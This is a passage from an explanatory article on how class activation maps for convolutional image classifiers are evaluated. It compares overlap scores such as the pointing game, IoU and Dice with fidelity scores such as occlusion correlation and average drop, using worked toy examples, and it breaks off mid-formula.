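# Heatmap overlap and model fidelity as measures of how interpretable a convolutional network is

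## Class activation maps and what the scores are meant to measure

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image pushed a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition program, towards a particular class such as "hen" or "pneumonia". Researchers rate these maps with two kinds of score. Overlap scores measure how well the highlighted regions match the object a person would point to, and fidelity scores measure how much those regions affect the network's output. Papers report both as evidence of interpretability, which roughly means that a person can understand why the network produced its output, but researchers disagree about whether either kind of score shows this.

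### From an image to a class score

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. The first layer slides a set of filters, which are small patches of weights, over this grid. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each filter's results form a new grid called a feature map. Later layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's feature maps, and pooling steps shrink the grids. A feature map deep in the network may respond to something as complex as an ear or a wheel, but its grid is coarse. In GoogLeNet, a widely studied network from 2014, it has only 7 by 7 cells. A training algorithm creates the filters by gradually adjusting their weights until the network labels its training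 images as accurately as it can.

The last step turns feature maps into class scores. In the simplest design the network averages each final feature map over all its cells, which leaves one number per map. Engineers call this global average pooling. Every class has its own list of weights, one for each feature map, and the class score is the weighted sum of the averages. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z for the number of cells, and wₖ for the weight that the chosen class gives to map k. The score S is then:

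S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

A final function, the softmax, converts the scores of all the classes into probabilities that sum to one.

### Building the map

The two sums in this formula can change places, and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built the original CAM on that fact. Instead of averaging each feature map and then weighting the averages, one can weight the maps first, add them cell by cell, and average at the end:

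M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j)

The grid M is the class activation map. The average of its cells equals the class score, apart from a constant term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero, so each cell contributes a definite share of the score. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

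For example, suppose the grid has four cells and the network has two final feature maps. The first responds to ears and has the values 0, 8, 4, 0. The second responds to water and has the values 4, 0, 0, 0. Their weights for the class "cat" are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum of the maps is −1, 4, 2, 0, and its average, 1.25, is the cat score.

Most later methods set negative cells to zero, which leaves 0, 4, 2, 0 in the toy case. The original CAM had no such step. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, added it because they wanted only the features that raise the class score, and because negative cells probably belong to other things in the picture. They also noted that their maps located objects less well without it, so overlap influenced the method from early on. But the toy cells now average 1.5, which no longer equals the class score, and the map omits the water that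 counted against the cat.

Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolating between cells, and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Both steps can mislead a viewer. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the smooth contours of the finished heatmap suggest detail that the grid doesn't contain. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that no choice of weights can resolve anything finer than a cell. Rescaling hides magnitude, because the hottest point gets the value 1 whether the network gave the class a high score or a low one.

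The original method works only on networks in which global average pooling comes directly before the class scores. Zhou and colleagues had to cut the last layers off existing networks, insert the pooling step and train again, at a cost of 1–2% in classification performance in most cases. Grad-CAM avoids this surgery by taking its weights from gradients. The gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which the class score rises when the value in one cell of one feature map rises slightly. Grad-CAM computes these rates in a single backward pass through the network, averages them over each feature map, and uses the averages as weights:

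αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

In a network with the original CAM design, every cell of map k has the same gradient, wₖ/Z, so the average, αₖ, is also wₖ/Z. By the equations in Selvaraju and colleagues' paper, αₖ and wₖ therefore differ by the constant factor 1/Z, although the paper describes them as identical. The factor has no effect once the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell, and averaging discards that variation.

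Several later methods address this loss. HiResCAM multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell before summing, LayerCAM does much the same at earlier layers with finer grids, and Grad-CAM++ changes the averaging to handle several instances of a class in one image. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Score-CAM weights each feature map by how the class score changes when the map masks the image, and Ablation-CAM by how the score changes when the map is deleted. These are all attribution methods, which produce a heatmap from a model, an image and a class.

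### Why researchers wanted numbers

Different methods can produce a dozen different heatmaps for a single prediction, and at first people chose between them largely by eye. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) asked how to evaluate a heatmap objectively, a question that, to their knowledge, nobody had raised before. They worried that people judge a heatmap by how well it matches what they already think should matter.

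Samek and colleagues warned that a heatmap is not a segmentation mask, or outline of the object, because evidence can also lie in the surroundings or in something absent. They used a handwritten 3 as an example. A heatmap that covers the whole digit explains little, because the highlighted strokes alone do not separate a 3 from an 8 or a 9. A more informative heatmap marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left where an 8 would have a stroke. They proposed destroying regions of the image in order of heat and recording how quickly the class score falls.

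Today's fidelity scores alter the image according to the heatmap and measure how the class score changes. Deletion removes pixels from hottest to coolest, insertion restores them in the same order, and average drop compares the class score for the full image with the score for the image masked by its heatmap. Overlap scores grew out of large collections of photographs in which people had already drawn a box or mask around each object. These drawings serve as reference regions. The pointing game checks whether the hottest pixel lies inside the region, and intersection over union divides the area that the heatmap and the region share by the area they cover together. "Heatmap intersection" has no standard formula and is best read as a loose name for these overlap scores.

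Selvaraju and colleagues made an early link between overlap and interpretability when they treated success at locating objects, along with studies of human viewers, as evidence that Grad-CAM's maps were interpretable. They tested faithfulness separately by covering one patch at a time in 2,510 images, recording the change in the class score, and comparing the resulting ranking of patches with the heatmap's. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for the original CAM, and neither is high on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. They also argued that interpretability and faithfulness conflict, since a fully faithful explanation would describe the entire model, which no one could take in.

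### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to images. They thought it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example was a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending alongside an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model, a combination they thought may be the worst case.

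Suppose a hospital prints a small cross in the corner of every chest X-ray from its pneumonia ward. A network trained on these films learns to detect the cross and scores very well on other films from the same hospital. One attribution method produces a heatmap that highlights the lungs, and another produces one that highlights the cross. A radiologist would find the lung map more plausible, and an overlap score that uses the lungs as its reference region would also rank it first. But painting over the cross makes the network's pneumonia score collapse, while painting over the lungs barely changes it, so the map of the cross is faithful to the network and the map of the lungs is not.

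The cross is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but isn't what the label names. Real networks learn such cues. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* swapped the laterality markers, which show left and right, between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. Adding a marker more common on positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

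Shortcuts explain why the two families of score can disagree. A faithful heatmap will look sensible if the network's mechanism is sensible, but it must look implausible if the mechanism is implausible, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) sets out. Overlap and fidelity therefore tend to agree on networks that use the object and to disagree on networks that use a shortcut, which is the kind of fault a heatmap ought to expose.

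*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the pointing game and intersection over union as measures of fidelity, alongside deletion and insertion. This makes sense if we know independently that a network recognises hens by their heads and bodies, because heat on the grass is then an error of the attribution method, and an overlap score will detect it. But the heatmap is usually supposed to establish what the network uses. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human labels from tests of faithfulness, because labels encode what the model should do and because an explanation has to cover wrong predictions as well as right ones. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report both kinds of score and call the reference region a proxy, since a network that uses the background will get a poor overlap score even from a faithful map.

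Plausibility is also a weak guide to whether a prediction is correct. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), which covers two network architectures and three sites in two countries, heatmaps for wrong findings were usually as anatomically plausible as those for correct findings. Heat in the right place also does not show which feature the network used there. *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks for medical images, raises this problem for glaucoma detection from photographs of the eye, where a network may use the wrong feature within the correct region.

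### One heatmap, a method or a network

A number such as "overlap 0.7" may describe a single heatmap, the attribution method that produced it, or the network under study, and papers sometimes switch between these meanings without saying so. Each score is calculated for one heatmap of one image. To evaluate a method, researchers average over many images and compare several methods on the same network. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) does this for networks that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For a given condition, every method runs on the same network, so any difference between two methods must come from the methods. A low value on its own is ambiguous, because the network may ignore the region or the method may fail to reveal that the network uses it.

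Claims about the network itself need more evidence. Samek and colleagues followed a small network through training and found that its heatmap score and accuracy rose together. They tentatively suggested that heatmap scores might help to judge networks, at least those with the same architecture, and left the question to later research. The idea is somewhat plausible, since a network that guesses at random will produce random heatmaps. But if network A scores higher than network B under Grad-CAM, A may rely more on the object, or Grad-CAM may describe A's architecture better. Using the same images and method for both networks does not show which explanation is right. Wan and colleagues also classify heatmaps as local explanations, meaning that each concerns one image, and even a thousand good ones do not give the rule by which the network decides.

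### What would make a score a valid proxy

A network's interpretability cannot be measured directly, as height can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses quantities of this kind, which social scientists call constructs and must infer from something observable. One of its examples is American health-care programmes that offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs. Many of the models that select these patients use the cost of care as a proxy for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had incurred very different costs from white patients with the same past needs. In one model, Black patients made up only 18% of those selected for help. Cost would be a poor proxy for need even if the cost figures were perfectly accurate.

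Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, from validity, whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Validity is a matter of degree and takes several kinds of evidence to support. By their criteria, a valid heatmap score should agree with other sound measures of the same quality. It should not depend on something else, such as how much of the picture the object fills. It should predict consequences of interpretability, such as whether people who see the heatmap can tell when the network will fail. Its validity also depends on what happens once people start to act on it. An overlap score could meet all of these criteria as a measure of plausibility and still be a poor measure of fidelity.

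Any such test also requires a decision about what the score should measure, because "interpretability" covers several properties. Wan and colleagues list understandability, fidelity, stability under small changes to the image, and speed of computation among the properties that researchers look for in an explanation. Measuring fidelity alone still requires choosing a test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three published tests of fidelity and prove that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

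## How overlap with the object is computed

Every overlap score is computed from a heatmap, which assigns a value h(i) to each pixel i, and a reference region G, which is the set of pixels inside the box or outline around the object (or around the diseased tissue in clinical studies). The formulas do not include the network's class score, so they cannot test whether the highlighted pixels affect the output.

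All overlap scores therefore assume that the network decides from the object alone. Heat outside the region is an error in the heatmap only if this assumption holds. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that nobody can guarantee the assumption for real photographs.

A heatmap with 16 cells is enough to show how the scores differ. The object fills the four central cells, in bold.

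| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | **1.0** | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | **0.6** | **0.4** | 0.1 |
| Row 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

### Scores that need no threshold

The pointing game counts an image as a hit if the hottest pixel lies inside the region and as a miss otherwise:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the game, calculating accuracy for each object category and then averaging over categories. The toy heatmap is a hit because the cell with the value 1.0 is part of the object. The other 15 values don't affect the result as long as they stay below 1.0, so the game doesn't measure how much of the object the heatmap covers or how much heat falls on the background. The result also doesn't depend on whether the network classified the image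 correctly, since the tester supplies the class. The original version widened each region by 15 pixels to make the comparison fairer to CAMs, which have coarse grids.

The pointing game remains popular because it is simple, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) cites earlier criticism that the game was too lenient and uses a stricter variant. The variant counts every pixel above a chosen value as a hit if it lies on the object and a miss if it does not. In the toy heatmap, four cells reach 0.5 and three of them lie on the object, so the accuracy is 0.75.

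Relevance mass accuracy, which Arras and colleagues proposed, uses all the values. It is the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the region:

mass accuracy = Σ h(i) over the pixels in G / Σ h(i) over all pixels

The central cells add up to 2.8 and the whole grid to 4.4, so the mass accuracy is 0.64. The energy-based pointing game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), is almost the same calculation with a box as the region. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) applies it to maps that have been enlarged and rescaled in the usual way, and rescaling can change the result. If every cell in the toy grid were 0.1 higher, the mass accuracy would be 3.2/6.0, or 0.53, and subtracting the minimum from every cell would bring it back to 0.64.

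Mass accuracy is high when the heat stays on the object, even if it covers little of the object. A heatmap with one hot cell on the object and zeros elsewhere gets a perfect score of 1. A heatmap with no heat has no score, because computing it would require dividing by zero. Grad-CAM occasionally produces such maps, and Arras and colleagues left them out of their analysis.

Their other score, relevance rank accuracy, uses the order of the values. If the region contains K pixels, the score is the share of the K hottest pixels that lie inside it:

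rank accuracy = |K hottest pixels ∩ G| / K

In the example K is 4. The four hottest cells have the values 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and one of the cells with 0.6 is outside the object, in the bottom left corner, so the rank accuracy is 3/4. Raising the hottest cell from 1.0 to 100 would not change this score but would raise the mass accuracy to 0.98. Arras and colleagues wanted both scores to require only that most of the relevance falls on the object. But a perfect rank accuracy requires every object pixel to be hotter than every background pixel, which is a strict requirement if the network recognises dogs by their faces.

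### Scores that need a threshold

The remaining scores treat the heatmap as a shape. Software chooses a threshold τ and keeps the set H of pixels whose value is at least τ. Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient then compare H with the region:

IoU = |H ∩ G| / |H ∪ G|

Dice = 2·|H ∩ G| / (|H| + |G|)

Dice equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank heatmaps of the same image in the same order, but their averages over several images can rank methods differently. For example, if one method has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images and another has 0.2 and 0.9, the second has the higher mean IoU (0.55 against 0.50) but the lower mean Dice (0.64 against 0.67).

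Both scores treat two kinds of error alike. False positives (FP) are background pixels that H includes, and false negatives (FN) are object pixels that it misses. The Tversky index gives each kind its own weight:

T = |H ∩ G| / (|H ∩ G| + α·FP + β·FN)

When α and β are both 1, the measure equals IoU, and when both are 0.5, it equals Dice. A high α favours precision, the share of H that lies on the object, while a high β favours recall, the share of the object that H covers.

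Box localization adds a step. In the usual procedure, as Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, describes it, software finds the largest connected patch in H, draws the tightest box around it, and calculates the IoU between this box and the reference box. An image usually counts as correct if the result is at least 0.5:

box accuracy(τ) = (number of images with box IoU ≥ 0.5) / (number of images)

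The table applies these formulas to the toy heatmap.

| Threshold | Cells kept on / off the object | IoU | Dice | Tversky, α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | Tversky, α = 0.2, β = 0.8 | Box IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 / 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 4 / 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 4 / 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
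| 0.15 | 4 / 3 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 improves the IoU but turns a perfect box into a miss. At 0.5, the hot corner cell touches the main patch only diagonally, so software that ignores diagonal contact drops the cell, and the box fits the object exactly. At 0.3, a neighbouring cell connects the corner to the patch, and the box grows to nine cells. Software that counts diagonal contact would draw the nine-cell box at 0.5 too, so even this small convention can change whether an image counts as correct.

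IoU and box accuracy favor heatmaps that cover the whole object. Arras and colleagues object that a classifier may rely on only part of it, in which case a heatmap that accurately shows what the network used will get a low IoU. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* shows how much favoring full coverage can change a ranking. On GoogLeNet, the paper's "contrastive" method scored 85.1% in the pointing game on a standard set of photographs, ahead of the original CAM's 80.8%. On ImageNet, a larger collection, the contrastive method's boxes were wrong for 57.0% of images, against 48.1% for CAM. A simpler version of the same method scored only 79.3% at pointing but had the lowest box error, 38.7%. The paper's explanation is that the contrastive method usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object.

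### How much the threshold matters

The toy heatmap's IoU ranges from 0.50 to 0.80 depending on the threshold. Other heatmaps reach their highest IoU at other thresholds, since some methods concentrate heat in a few pixels and others spread it widely. A single fixed threshold therefore favours the methods whose values suit it.

Rescaling each heatmap by its own maximum also lets one extreme pixel shift all the others relative to the threshold. Suppose the toy heatmap's hottest cell doubled to 2.0. After rescaling, every other cell would have half its old value, only one cell would reach 0.5, and the IoU at that threshold would fall from 0.60 to 0.25, even though the order of the cells had not changed. Bae et al. (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proposed setting the threshold by a percentile of the values, which a single extreme pixel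 barely affects. Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, instead rescale all heatmaps by values from the whole dataset. They found that, with separate rescaling, a photograph of a cat could receive more heat for the class "dog" than a correctly classified photograph of a dog.

Thresholds had a large effect in weakly supervised object localization, which trains networks on image labels alone and uses their heatmaps to find objects. The original CAM paper set the threshold at 0.2 of the heatmap's maximum. One later method used 0.15, another used a grid search, and a third used a threshold chosen by "observing a few qualitative results". Papers reported steady progress over CAM between 2016 and 2019, with the best published localization accuracy rising from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to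 62.3% on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, tested whether the heatmaps had really improved. They first changed the score. The published accuracies required both a correct class and a good box, so a better classifier could raise them without any change in the heatmaps. Choe and colleagues supplied the correct class every time. They also reported each method's box accuracy at whichever threshold gave the best result over the whole dataset:

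MaxBoxAcc = maximum over τ of box accuracy(τ)

Where outlines were available, they used pixel average precision, which combines precision and recall at every threshold:

PxAP = Σₗ precision(τₗ) · (recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁))

Here the thresholds run from high to low, so each step adds the precision at that threshold, weighted by the extra fraction of the object that the heatmap now covers. The toy heatmap scores 0.89.

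They then compared CAM with five later methods on three network architectures and three datasets. For each combination, they tried 30 random training settings per method and picked the best using the same small set of images with boxes or outlines. CAM averaged 63.8%, and the later methods averaged between 62.7% and 64.0%, with Hide-and-Seek the highest. An extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), averaged the box score over IoU cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and compared the networks as they stood at the end of training. CAM then averaged 64.5%, and all five later methods scored lower. Choe and colleagues attribute the earlier progress partly to thresholds, uneven tuning and better classification. For instance, in their pictures of a duck, some later methods spread heat over more of its body, but the boxes were not much better once each method had its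 own best threshold.

Finding the best threshold requires reference regions. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) chose models using only class labels and set thresholds from the image itself, and localization became significantly worse. MaxBoxAcc is therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how well a method will find objects in practice.

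### Boxes, outlines and easy pictures

A box takes less work to draw than an outline, but it includes background. If the toy object were an L that filled all the central cells except the one with 0.8, its box would still contain all four. The mass accuracy would be 0.64 with the box and 0.45 (2.0/4.4) with the outline. Heat between a giraffe's legs also counts as correct if the region is a box. The *Score-CAM* paper used boxes but acknowledged that outlines would be more accurate.

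Large objects make it easier to score well on every measure. A uniform heatmap has a mass accuracy equal to the object's share of the image, which is 0.25 in the toy case and would be 0.60 for an object that filled 60% of the image. With that larger object, a box around the whole image would also have an IoU of 0.60 and count as a correct localization. For this reason, *Score-CAM* excluded images in which the object filled more than half the image, along with images that had more than one box for the class. On 500 of the remaining ImageNet images, 63.7% of Score-CAM's heat fell inside the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM.

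That gap was much smaller than 15.6 points in two later papers. *IS-CAM* (2020) applied the same score to the same type of network, VGG-16, using 2,000 random ImageNet pictures, and found 43.1% for Score-CAM and 42.7% for Grad-CAM. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* used 1,000 random pictures and found 51.1% and 47.8%, respectively. The choice of pictures probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because including large objects should raise the percentages, yet Score-CAM scored lower in both papers than in the original test. Differences in software or heatmap preparation may also have contributed.

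Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, which raises the score of any heatmap that is hot there. A heatmap that always lit up the four central cells would get a perfect result in the toy example without using the network. In the original pointing-game experiments, choosing the exact centre of every picture scored 69.5%, while one established attribution method scored 68.1% on one of the networks. The experimenters therefore also reported results for harder pictures, where the object covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category was present. On these, the centre scored 42.6% and CAM scored 61.9%, so CAM's lead over the centre grew from 11 points on the full set to 19.

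Choe and colleagues included a similar baseline, a round blob of heat in the middle of every image. It averaged 52.3% in their first study, compared with 63.8% for CAM. On the bird photographs, 66% of the randomly chosen training settings did worse than the blob. The extended version also covered several methods that calculate heat from gradients at the input pixels. On a dataset with outlines, the best of these averaged 57.5%, compared with 60.5% for CAM. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, averaged about 45%, below the blob's 46.7%. An overlap score is hard to interpret without such a baseline, because 50% may be lower than the score from using no explanation method at all.

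### A 2026 alternative to IoU

Costa, Moura and Alvim (2026), in *How Can One Choose the Best CAM-Based Explainability Method*, propose giving up the threshold. They argue that the best threshold differs between images and methods, and that applying one discards information about which parts of the heatmap are hottest. They also replace the single reference box with boxes drawn by 50 people around the chihuahua in each of 17 photographs that a ResNet-50 network had classified correctly. Each pixel's reference value was the number of boxes that contained it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

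The task is then to compare two grids of numbers, u and v. One of the 12 distances that Costa and colleagues tried is based on a weighted form of IoU, also known as the Jaccard coefficient:

distance = 1 − Σ min(uᵢ, vᵢ) / Σ max(uᵢ, vᵢ)

If both grids contain only zeros and ones, the fraction is ordinary IoU. In the toy example, with 1 for each object cell and 0 elsewhere, the minima sum to 2.8 and the maxima to 5.6, so the weighted IoU is 0.50. Removing all the heat outside the object would raise it only to 0.70, because three of the object's cells have heat values below 1. The weighted version needs no threshold, but a heatmap still scores higher if it covers the whole object evenly.

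To choose among the distances, Costa and colleagues asked a second group of people which of nine heatmaps best explained the important parts of the dog, then checked which distance produced the ranking closest to the voters'. Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between cells) and correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between the grids) each came closest for 6 of the 17 images, including ties. Weighted IoU came closest for 4.

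This is weak evidence for a new standard. The margins are small, all the photographs show one breed of dog, and ordinary IoU was not among the 12 candidates, so the experiment does not show that any of them improves on it. The vote may also have been split between two identical heatmaps. Grad-CAM came last with 54 of 850 votes, but a related method, XGrad-CAM, had the same distances on every image and received 55. Costa and colleagues suspect a software bug. If the two heatmaps were identical, their combined 109 votes would have put them fourth. Even if the evidence were stronger, the winning distance would be a measure of plausibility, because the target was human perception.

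### From single images to a whole network

Every formula so far rates heatmaps, although researchers often want to rate networks. Colombo, Fiorenza and Mongardi, in *A Flexible Metric-Based Approach to Assess Neural Network Interpretability in Image Classification*, a 2023 workshop paper, combine overlap on many images into one number for a network's "interpretability power". They calculate the Tversky index for each image at a given threshold, average it over the N images, and repeat this for thresholds 0.05 apart:

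T̄(τ) = (1/N) Σₙ T(Hₙ(τ), Gₙ)

The network's score is the area under the curve of the average plotted against the threshold. For the toy heatmap alone, with equal weights of 0.5, the area is about 0.65. Using the area avoids having to pick one threshold, but it favours heatmaps that are equally hot all over the object, because they keep their full shape at every threshold while graded heatmaps shrink to a few pixels as the threshold rises.

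Colombo and colleagues tried the score on five networks, including a vision transformer (ViT), which has no convolutional layers. They collected 307 photographs of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, such as parachutes and petrol pumps, and outlined each object by hand. They then used Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps for the 300 photographs that all five networks classified correctly.

| Network | α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | α = 0.2, β = 0.8 |
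|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| ViT-Base | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

MobileNet ranks first when false positives count more, InceptionV3 ranks first when missed parts of the object count more, and the two are almost equal when both errors have the same weight. The paper's formula applies the weight α to missed pixels, but its text describes α as the weight on false positives. The text is probably right, because Colombo and colleagues report that InceptionV3's heatmaps spread beyond the objects, which fits InceptionV3's rise towards the right of the table.

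A single score per network also doesn't show which parts of the object the heatmaps cover. Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, calculate a separate score for each labelled part, using a threshold of 0.5 and the F1 score, which is another name for Dice. Background pixels can't be assigned to a particular part, so they use the precision for the whole object in place of the precision for the part. With Grad-CAM heatmaps refined by combining several scales, the median score was 0.39 for VGG-16 and 0.50 for a small vision transformer, although the two networks had similar classification error rates of 28.4% and 27.8%.

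The larger transformer's low scores in Colombo and colleagues' table are harder to interpret. Its heatmaps sometimes marked the object and sometimes only the background, even within one class, and Colombo and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency makes the network less interpretable. But the area under the curve would be low both if the transformer really recognised some parachutes by the sky and if Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, marked the wrong regions.

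## How fidelity to the model is computed

To find out whether a network recognises some parachutes by the sky, a tester can cover the sky and run the network again. Fidelity scores quantify this kind of test. Nobody has to outline the object, but the tester needs access to the network and may have to run it hundreds of times per image.

In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for the chosen class on image x, h(i) is the heat on region i, and x∖S is the image after the tester has removed the regions in the set S. The network needs a value for every pixel, so the tester removes a region by replacing its pixels with a substitute, such as black, a blur or an average colour.

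### A network with three regions

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, and the class score depends on which of them the network can see.

| Visible regions | A, B, C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A | B | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Region A raises the score from 0.05 to 0.60 on its own. Region B alone adds 0.35 and region C alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.80.

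This makes it hard to say which region matters most. If the network is given only one region, A is the most useful. But removing A from the whole image lowers the score by only 0.10, because B and C still support the class. Removing B lowers it by 0.33, because C contributes little without B. One heatmap might therefore rank the regions A, B, C and another might rank them B, A, C, and both rankings are defensible.

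### Comparing the heatmap with an occlusion map

Grad-CAM's own test of faithfulness used a second heatmap as the standard. An occlusion map records how far the class score falls when a patch covers each position in turn:

o(i) = f(x) − f(x∖{i})

Selvaraju and colleagues tried square patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. They then computed the rank correlation between the occlusion map and the heatmap. The most common version is Spearman's, which for n positions without ties is:

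ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between position i's rank in one map and its rank in the other. In the three-region example, covering A lowers the score by 0.10, covering B by 0.33 and covering C by 0.05, so the occlusion map ranks them B, A, C. A heatmap with the same ranking has a correlation of 1 with the occlusion map, and a heatmap that ranks them A, B, C has a correlation of 0.5.

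Guided Grad-CAM scored highest, at 0.261. It multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by a finer map of individual pixels, which comes from guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM alone scored 0.254, and guided backpropagation alone scored 0.168. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods, but the scores of all five methods they tested fell within a range of 0.1.

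The correlations may be low partly because every position has equal weight. Most background patches barely affect the class score, so their order in the occlusion map is close to arbitrary, and failing to reproduce that order lowers a heatmap's correlation. The occlusion map is also an incomplete standard because it is made by covering one patch at a time, so a region like A looks unimportant whenever other regions can make up for its loss.

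### Showing only the highlighted part

Average drop tests the reverse case, in which the network sees only what the heatmap highlights. The tester rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each pixel by its heat. The hottest pixels keep their brightness, the coldest turn black, and those in between darken. If Yᵢ is the class score for full image i and Oᵢ is the score for the masked version, then over N images:

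average drop = (100/N) Σᵢ max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%, and lower values are better. If the masked image gets a higher score than the full one, perhaps because the mask hides a distracting object, the formula counts the drop as zero. A companion score counts these images:

average increase = (100/N) · (number of images with Oᵢ > Yᵢ)

A higher average increase is better. Despite its name, the score does not measure how large the increases are, so a rise of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 0.5. Average drop and average increase can disagree. In the first tests of Grad-CAM++, which introduced both scores, Grad-CAM++ had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM on photographs from the PASCAL collection (19.5% against 28.5%), but Grad-CAM had the higher average increase (21.4% against 19.0%).

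In the three-region example, a heatmap with the value 1 on A and 0 elsewhere lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.60, a drop of 37%. Adding B reduces the drop to 5%, and adding C reduces it to zero. A uniform heatmap therefore gets a perfect result, because it hides nothing. The drop depends on the heatmap's values as well as their order. Squaring every value would leave the ranking of the pixels unchanged but would darken the masked image and probably increase the drop.

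Later papers do not always print the same formula. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) divides by Oᵢ instead of Yᵢ, which makes a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 a drop of 700% instead of 87.5%. This may be a misprint, because ADCC, a composite score the paper discusses, subtracts the average drop from 1 and would often go wrong with such large values. ADCC combines average drop with two other heatmap measures, and the paper's own composite, ARCC, replaces average drop with ROAD, described below. It helps to check the denominator before comparing average drops from different papers.

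### Removing regions in order

Average drop alters each image once, while another group of tests alters it step by step, following the heatmap's ranking, and records the class score after each step.

The oldest of these is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), from Samek and colleagues. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after the tester has replaced the k hottest regions, and the test stops after L replacements, the score for one image is:

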